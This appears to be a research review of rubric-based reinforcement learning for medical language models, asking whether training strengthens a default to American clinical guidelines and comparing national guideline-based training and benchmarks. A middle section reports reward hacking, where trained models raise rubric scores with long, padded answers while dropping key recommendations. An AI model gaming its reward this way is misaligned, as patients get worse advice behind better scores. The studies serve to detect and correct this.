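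In the HealthBench splits, the same group of physicians wrote the training and test criteria. A model can raise its test score by learning to respond to the user's circumstances, but also by learning to supply American facts if some criteria require them in answers to users who named no country. Ye and colleagues report significant gains in context awareness, the category that covers regional constraints. This is the most encouraging sign in these studies that training might weaken the default, but the category also covers many details unrelated to country.

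Lan and colleagues' method trains on one category of criteria at a time, such as accuracy or context awareness. When they combined all the categories, the rewards for different answers to a question became more alike, with a variance of 0.10 compared with 0.20 for context awareness alone. A criterion about the user's country could therefore have more influence if a developer trained on context awareness separately.

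*ClinAlign* (2026) reports that models improved more when physicians had edited the model-drafted rubrics used in training. If those edits change what a model learns, the country where the physicians practice could matter, although this comparison doesn't test that.

Several teams want to reduce the need for physicians to write criteria for every question. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes reusable general criteria and reports results competitive with those from criteria people wrote for individual questions. A general criterion is less likely to contain an American phone number, but it may leave the grader to decide which guideline counts as correct. *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes training with model-written criteria and warns that errors in the criteria or the grading "can become training signals". An American threshold in a rubric for a patient in Leeds would be such an error.

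### What developers say about their rubrics

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research built RubricsTree, a collection of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for personal health assistants. A panel led by a physician developed the criteria after reviewing 4,000 user queries. A language model selects the relevant criteria for each query, taking the user's profile into account. Using the collection as a training reward raised Qwen models' HealthBench scores by up to 66.7% in relative terms. Such a system could apply British criteria to British patients if the collection included those criteria and the profile stated the country.

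*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company Baichuan produced its rubrics. Language models proposed criteria, and the company's clinical experts chose the suitable ones and gave each a weight from −10 to +10. The team then trained a separate model to write rubrics for new cases. Its rubrics agreed with the experts' in 92.7% of comparisons, but two criteria counted as agreeing if they assessed the same aspect of an answer, such as diagnostic accuracy. A criterion with the American blood pressure threshold could therefore have counted as agreeing with one that had the Chinese threshold.

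Baichuan comes closest to making a claim about national guidelines. It attributes its model's performance against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 57 Chinese cases to closer adherence to Chinese guidelines. But the two models differ in training text, developer and size, so the comparison doesn't show what rubric training contributed. Testing Baichuan's model before and after rubric training would show its effect.

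*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes Baichuan's next model, whose main reward comes from two checks. One uses detailed criteria to score adherence to clinical guidelines, and the other compares individual claims with authoritative outside sources. Such a system would favor whichever country's guidelines and sources its developers chose.

*Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) describes training with rewards based on clinical guidelines, which it acknowledges come mainly from high-income countries. The evaluation measures agreement with the guidelines' decision paths and reference answers, not which recommendation the model chooses when two countries' guidelines disagree.

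OpenAI has said that physicians' feedback informed its models' training, but has not said that it used HealthBench's rubrics as rewards, so it is unclear how closely the published experiments resemble ChatGPT's training.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A model can score higher without giving better advice, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained model's HealthBench score rose 5.5 points, but its score on the benchmark's consensus criteria, which the team had not used in training, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation.

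The team attributes this to the way rubrics add up points, which lets a model that misses the most important decision make up the loss with easier items. To test this, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and graded them again. Naming one more specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

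If a rubric's criteria name American drugs or agencies, a model trained on it could learn to mention them whether or not they help the user. A model could also ignore the user's country and make up the lost points with general advice about diet, exercise and warning signs.

The team's remedy is to group related criteria and award points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. For a blood pressure question, a physician could group the local threshold with the treatment advice that follows from it, so that a correct British phone number could not compensate for an American treatment plan. In the team's experiments, grouping criteria and adding conditions that cancel a group's points raised the score on the consensus criteria from 26.0% to 36.8%, still well below the untrained model's 54.1%.

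A better grader doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts at Scale AI, a training-data company. They used a weak grader in one run and a strong one in another, and checked both graders against three leading models. During training, the share of newly earned points that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

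Even after training with the strong grader, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the points in the training rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

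HealthBench has a similar but smaller imbalance, at 76% and 23%. A model trained on it might therefore learn to list several countries' recommendations, since adding a threshold can earn points and seldom loses any. That would nominally weaken the American default, but a patient in Britain would still have to find the relevant recommendation in a long answer.

Other language models, rather than physicians, judged most of the answers in both studies. The evidence that quality fell therefore comes from models that may also default to American guidelines. The finding is more credible because models from different companies each rated the medical answers as worse, but neither study's judges checked for answers based on the wrong country's guideline.

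### Whether the effect would spread to other conditions

Training on blood pressure questions could change only a model's answers about blood pressure, or it could change how the model handles differences between countries on any medical topic. General habits seem to spread beyond the training questions. Mahmoud and colleagues' model gave more complete but less concise answers on HealthBench, although they had not trained it on that benchmark. *ClinAlign* reports that training on medical rubrics also improved scores on Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark of general requests.

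The habit of asking for the user's location may carry over to other topics. A model that learned to ask before classifying a blood pressure reading might also ask before recommending a cancer screening test. Individual facts are less likely to carry over, because learning that hypertension starts at 140/90 in England doesn't teach a model when NICE recommends a statin.

If so, training could strengthen the default more easily than it could correct it. A model that already knows American recommendations for many conditions would only need to become more willing to give them. To follow British guidelines instead, it would also need to know what they recommend. The Google study by Bergamaschi and colleagues suggests that this knowledge is often missing. *JHealthBench-L* also gives little reason to expect training to correct the default, since adding reinforcement learning to two Japanese models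 brought no significant gain on Japan-specific criteria.

This asymmetry is only a hypothesis. A model that learned to ask for the country and retrieve its guideline could give correct local advice about conditions it never encountered in training.

### The missing experiment

To settle the question, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rubrics and compare them on cases where two countries' guidelines conflict. Bergamaschi and colleagues' 731 pairs of American and International criteria would be a suitable start, but another team would need BMJ's permission to use them or would need to write its own cases. Researchers would also need to check the International criteria against one country's guidelines, such as Britain's.

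Each case should have three versions, with the patient in the United States, in Britain or in no stated country. The researchers would then compare five versions of the model:

| Version of the model | Criterion about the guideline |
|---|---|
| Untrained | None |
| Control | None, but training on all the other criteria |
| Fixed American | Requires the American recommendation in every case |
| Fixed British | Requires the British recommendation in every case |
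| Conditional | Requires the recommendation for the stated country, or a request for the country if none is stated |

The control is necessary because rubric training makes answers longer, and a longer answer may mention more countries. The fixed British version would show whether the direction of the effect depends on the criterion. If the share of American answers rose even with British criteria, something else in the training, such as the grader, would be the cause.

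All trained versions should use the same prompts, point values and number of updates. The grader should have the relevant guideline text for each case, and clinicians from both countries should check a sample of its grades. In a further run, the researchers could add a bonus for American recommendations, as Wang and colleagues did for other features, to measure how much a biased grader matters.

Fan and Yoon's training method already uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single fact, such as a patient's age, and gives each prompt its own rubric. The researchers could use the country as that fact. Before training, they should also check whether the model can apply each British recommendation when given its text, and whether it ever produces the recommendation without the text. Otherwise, a failed correction could mean either that the rubric didn't work or that the model had no British answer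 to reinforce.

A different model, not shown which version wrote each final answer, should classify the answers as following American guidelines, following British guidelines, giving both with the countries labelled, asking for the country, or doing none of these. The total rubric score would hide these differences. If rubric training strengthens the default, the version trained with fixed American criteria should give more American answers than the control when no country is stated, and perhaps even when the patient is in Britain. If conditional criteria correct the default, the version trained with them should give more British answers to British patients without giving fewer American answers to American ones.

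To find out whether the effect spreads, the researchers should keep about a third of the conditions out of training. With Bergamaschi and colleagues' cases, that would leave roughly 240 for the test and a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points around a result of 50%. The 30 imaging cases that Bazerbachi and colleagues wrote would give a margin of about 18 points, too wide to detect a modest change. Each version would also need several training runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Fan and Yoon could not measure this, nor could Mahmoud and colleagues, because both groups trained each version only once.

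## Training and grading on national guidelines

Rubric training can only reinforce answers that a model already gives at least occasionally. A model that has never learned a country's recommendations therefore needs another source for them, such as training text that developers make from the country's guidelines. Evaluators can take their grading criteria from the same guidelines.

### Brazilian guidelines as training text

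Brazil's public health system, the SUS, covers more than 200 million people, and its managers must follow the health ministry's clinical guidelines. For *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected all 178 guidelines available in March 2026 and used them to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open Chinese model with about 14 billion parameters.

Models learn facts better from varied wordings, so the team had four language models rewrite each guideline as paraphrases and encyclopedia-style articles. For half of the guidelines, the models also wrote questions with worked answers. This expanded the text from 5.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 70 million. The team then trained Qwen to predict the next word in the expanded text.

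The team also built two tests from the guidelines:

- HealthBench-BR contains 1,780 statements to label true or false. GPT-5.2 wrote them in pairs, one faithful to the guideline and one with a changed detail, such as a dose. Despite the name, the test has no rubrics.

- PCDT-QA contains 890 open questions. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a reference answer based on the guideline.

Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for labelling a statement correctly and giving at least 50 words of reasoning. This stage used statements from 89 of the guidelines. The table gives scores on the other 89, which had appeared in Qwen's training as paraphrases and articles but never as questions.

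| Model | True/false statements | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 59.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen, guideline text only | 71.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen, guideline text and reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen, untrained, with guideline search | 87.9% | 86.7% |
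| Qwen, fully trained, with guideline search | 94.0% | 93.3% |

Reinforcement learning alone added only 1.5 points on the open questions, while the guideline text added 58.4. The reward was based on true/false labels rather than rubric scores, but the result supports the idea that a model needs to learn a country's recommendations before rewards can do much to reinforce them.

The fully trained Qwen beat much better-known models, but those models answered from memory. When the untrained Qwen could search the guidelines, it scored slightly higher than the trained version without search. The team had shortened long guidelines before rewriting them, removing about 38% of the text, which may partly explain the difference.

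Training on a guideline can also make a model less responsive to the text it retrieves. With a keyword search tool, the untrained Qwen labelled 90.0% of statements correctly, but the version trained only on guideline text labelled 73.9% correctly. Abonizio and colleagues suspect that the trained model partly overrode the passages it found. Adding reinforcement learning raised its score to 95.3%. They did not test revised guidelines, but a model that overrides retrieved text might keep recommending an outdated dose even after retrieving the new guideline.

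Training on the guideline text also made Qwen worse at other tasks. Its average on five other tests fell from 68.8% to 64.1%, and its score for following instructions fell from 79.7% to 69.3%. Even on questions from Brazilian medical residency exams, its score dropped from 67.8% to 63.3%. Mixing ordinary web text into the training barely raised the average. These scores were measured before the reinforcement learning stage, and the paper gives none for the final model.

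These results don't show whether models default to American guidelines, because the false statements contain altered details that need not match American recommendations. A better test would use the American recommendation as the false statement wherever it differs from the Brazilian one. The researchers also did not ask about patients outside Brazil, so the trained model might give Brazilian advice to someone writing in Portuguese from Lisbon.

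### Chinese cases and Chinese criteria

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,500 cases in Chinese that the Chinese company Alibaba built with 141 physicians. The cases are based on the physicians' experience and real patient records. Each case has 30 criteria, which GPT-5.1 marks as met or not met.

To avoid rewarding scattered correct details, ClinConsensus gives no credit for an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria. Above that threshold:

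score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

An answer that meets 9 criteria scores 0, one that meets 10 scores 4.8%, and one that meets 15 scores 28.6%. To set the threshold, the team had physicians answer 285 of the cases. Their answers met 10.19 criteria on average, but the median was 9, so at least half would have scored 0. The threshold reflects how many criteria a doctor typically meets, and Zheng and colleagues say it should not be used as a safety standard.

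GPT-5.2 ranked first of the 11 models with 32.9%, followed by Baichuan M3 with 27.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 26.9%. Alibaba's own Qwen3.5 Plus was just behind Claude, and Grok 4.1 Fast came last with 17.8%. Baichuan scored higher than Claude on questions from patients and the public (31.0% to 25.2%) but lower on those from professionals (25.7% to 28.0%). The scores are low partly because the team had removed cases on which earlier models met more than half of the criteria.

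GPT-5.2's lead shows that an American company's model can do well on a Chinese benchmark. Across all the models, answers met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as communication and disclaimers, and 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical details of a case. The published results don't show how many criteria were missed because the answer left something out and how many because it gave advice from foreign guidelines.

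The physicians had 73 general criteria to guide their rubric writing. Under one, answers should use Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, then pan-Asian ones, and then guidelines written mainly for European, American or Asian populations. An answer should explain why it used a lower-priority source. Under other criteria, models should not suggest drugs that China's regulator has not approved, and should direct patients to the right level of hospital in the Chinese system.

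These are suitable standards for a patient in Shanghai. But the priority order does not depend on where the patient lives, so applying it to a Chinese speaker in Toronto would replace an American default with a Chinese one. If a developer used such criteria as a training reward, with only cases from China, the model would not be rewarded for adapting its answers to the patient's location. Adding cases from Chinese speakers in other countries, with criteria based on local guidelines, would reduce that risk. Zheng and colleagues use the benchmark only for evaluation, and say that it would need new validation in another health system.

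### Criteria derived from guidelines

Mutisya and colleagues, who work mainly at the Kenyan company Qhala, want grading criteria based on published guidelines instead of individual physicians' judgement. They argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion can turn one clinician's habits into a standard. They also criticize its sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases, which a physician who has never treated them may not think to include.

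They propose to link each reward to a dated version of a guideline and give more weight to recommendations with stronger evidence, using GRADE, a widely used system for rating how certain evidence is. They also propose "contextual override logic", presumably to let local circumstances change which answers count as correct.

When a guideline changed, developers could then find every affected criterion. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the proposal drew on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines but that the team ran no evaluation.

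*GAPS* describes a working version of this idea, built by Peking University People's Hospital and the Chinese company Ant Group. The researchers chose one guideline, on the most common form of lung cancer, collected the studies it cites, and followed their citations two levels further. Language models then used this material to write questions, ranging from simple facts to cases that the evidence only partly covers.

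To write a rubric, a language model turns each question into a search for a particular kind of patient, treatment, comparison and outcome. It searches guidelines first, then reviews of many studies, then individual trials. From the results, it lists the points an answer must, should or could include, along with possible errors. It grades the errors by how much harm they could do, and one dangerous error reduces the whole score to zero.

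The resulting benchmark has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. The automated grading agreed with five senior clinicians in 90% of cases. That figure does not measure whether the criteria suit the patient's country.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Chinese specialists wrote the grading criteria themselves but had to link every medical claim to a source, which three other clinicians checked. They also matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, so that a test result "suggestive of" a disease was not presented as proof of it. This method keeps the physicians' judgement about what matters in a case and shows where each medical claim comes from.

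### Problems with relying on guidelines

Deriving grading criteria from guidelines makes an American standard easier to see but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose the guideline. The Beijing team behind GAPS chose the American NCCN guideline, so GAPS would score a model's advice to a patient in Beijing by an American standard. An answer that recommended a drug approved in the United States but not in China could gain points under GAPS and lose them under ClinConsensus.

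Choosing a country may not be enough to determine which guidelines apply. Qhala's *Beyond the Benchmark* cites a study that found health workers in Kenya using more than 90 different clinical guidelines. One of the general criteria in *Health-SCORE* is agreement with "the latest clinical guidelines", which in Kenya could mean any of these.

Guidelines also go out of date. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from NICE guidelines downloaded on 16 July 2025. NICE changed its hypertension guideline in February 2026, so a system still using that copy would miss the change. An outdated recommendation is harder to notice in a trained model, because it is spread through the model's parameters and has no date attached.

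Many countries lack guidelines for some conditions and have to borrow them. Mutisya and colleagues' override could account for drugs or equipment that are unavailable locally, if local clinicians decide when it applies.

Grading answers against guidelines is difficult when a patient has several illnesses, even in countries with many guidelines. An arthritis guideline might suggest ibuprofen, while a heart failure guideline warns against it. A rubric built only from the arthritis guideline could reward a dangerous answer for a patient with both conditions. Reconciling the two guidelines takes the kind of clinical judgement that guideline-based criteria were supposed to replace.

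GAPS includes a few questions that guidelines don't fully answer, such as how to manage a suspicious lung nodule during pregnancy. GPT-5's score fell from 0.72 on factual questions to 0.45 on these, and the other models scored below 0.35. These figures are rough because there were only seven such questions. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on questions that guidelines don't cover and lets them search published case reports. Such reports may be the best evidence available for a rare problem, though a report on one patient can't show what usually works.

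Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to treating any guideline as the truth, because they consider guidelines coarse summaries that often hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They want developers to train and test models on real patients' outcomes after treatment, so that AI can eventually help write guidelines. Better outcome data could show that a guideline is wrong, but it would not settle disagreements over cost or equipment.

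### Cost, upkeep and small countries

*Health-SCORE* reports that HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. The Health-SCORE team needed two experts for several weeks to check a set of reusable criteria. ClinConsensus took far more work per case. Writing a case took a physician 8 to 16 hours and reviewing it took another 2 to 4, for a total of roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours. The ClinConsensus team estimates that construction cost about 1.6 million yuan, or 640 yuan per case.

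The other approaches replace much of this work with software. Their papers don't report total costs, so the table compares the human work each approach needs and what happens when a guideline changes.

| Approach | Human work reported | When a guideline changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting HealthBench to Japan | About an hour of physicians' time planned per conversation | Physicians revise the affected criteria |
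| ClinConsensus | 10–20 physician-hours per case | Physicians revise the affected cases and criteria |
| *GAPS* | Five clinicians checked the grading | Software rebuilds the questions and criteria, and clinicians check them again |
| Abonizio and colleagues' training | No physician hours given | Models rewrite the guideline and developers retrain |
| Guideline search | No physician hours given | The operator replaces the document |

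The Brazilian project turned each guideline into 80 or 120 new documents, so a revision to one guideline would mean generating that many again, training the model further and rechecking it for lost skills. With a search system, the revised guideline replaces the old one the same day.

Small countries gain most from search. A country's ten guidelines might be too little text to train a model on, but all ten can be loaded into a searchable collection. The country can also add World Health Organization guidance for conditions its own guidelines don't cover. Someone still has to keep the collection current. Cornick, Picken and colleagues (2025) describe the volume of new guidelines as overwhelming for primary care clinicians in *Addressing health information inequities*, and a small health ministry could also struggle to keep up.

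A national test can be quite small. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) has 142 questions based on current Australian rules on subsidized drugs, billing, doctors' legal duties, emergencies, vaccines and screening. If a model scored 80%, the margin of error would be between 6 and 7 points, which is too wide to separate models with similar scores but narrow enough to identify a model that doesn't know the rules.

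Local health workers can also supply the questions. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. This helps a test cover the problems that patients there have, which a guideline written in another country may overlook, but someone still has to decide which answers are right.

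### National models and adaptive systems

A separate national model makes most sense when all its users work in one health system with mandatory guidelines, such as Brazil's SUS. A hospital there might want a small model on its own computers, and a fixed Brazilian standard would suit nearly all its patients. Abonizio and colleagues' results suggest that the hospital should try guideline search before paying for training. If search works well but leaves too many errors, training could be worth the cost, provided the hospital also tests the model on revised guidelines and ordinary tasks.

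An adaptive system is better for a chatbot with users in many countries, because the developer can keep one general model and change the documents it consults instead of maintaining dozens of models. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes a medical system called AMIE that could consult 527 NICE documents and 100 from BMJ Best Practice. A developer could give the same kind of system a Kenyan or Brazilian collection.

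The system then has to identify the right country and find the right document. In one version of the Google study, the model chose up to five titles from a catalogue of 354 titles in the American edition of BMJ Best Practice. An international system would have to choose from several countries' catalogues, and might pick an American document because its title matched the question best. Limiting the search to the patient's country would prevent this, and the system could fall back on a clearly labelled foreign guideline if it found no local one.

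National tests are useful even for an international model. Epstein suggests that regulators set a standard on local rules and let a clinical product use any model that meets it. A developer could run an adaptive system on Australian, Brazilian and Chinese tests, stating the country each time. The developer should also add patients who write in Portuguese from Lisbon or in Chinese from Toronto, because a model that had learned only one default per language could pass the national tests and still give those patients the wrong country's advice.
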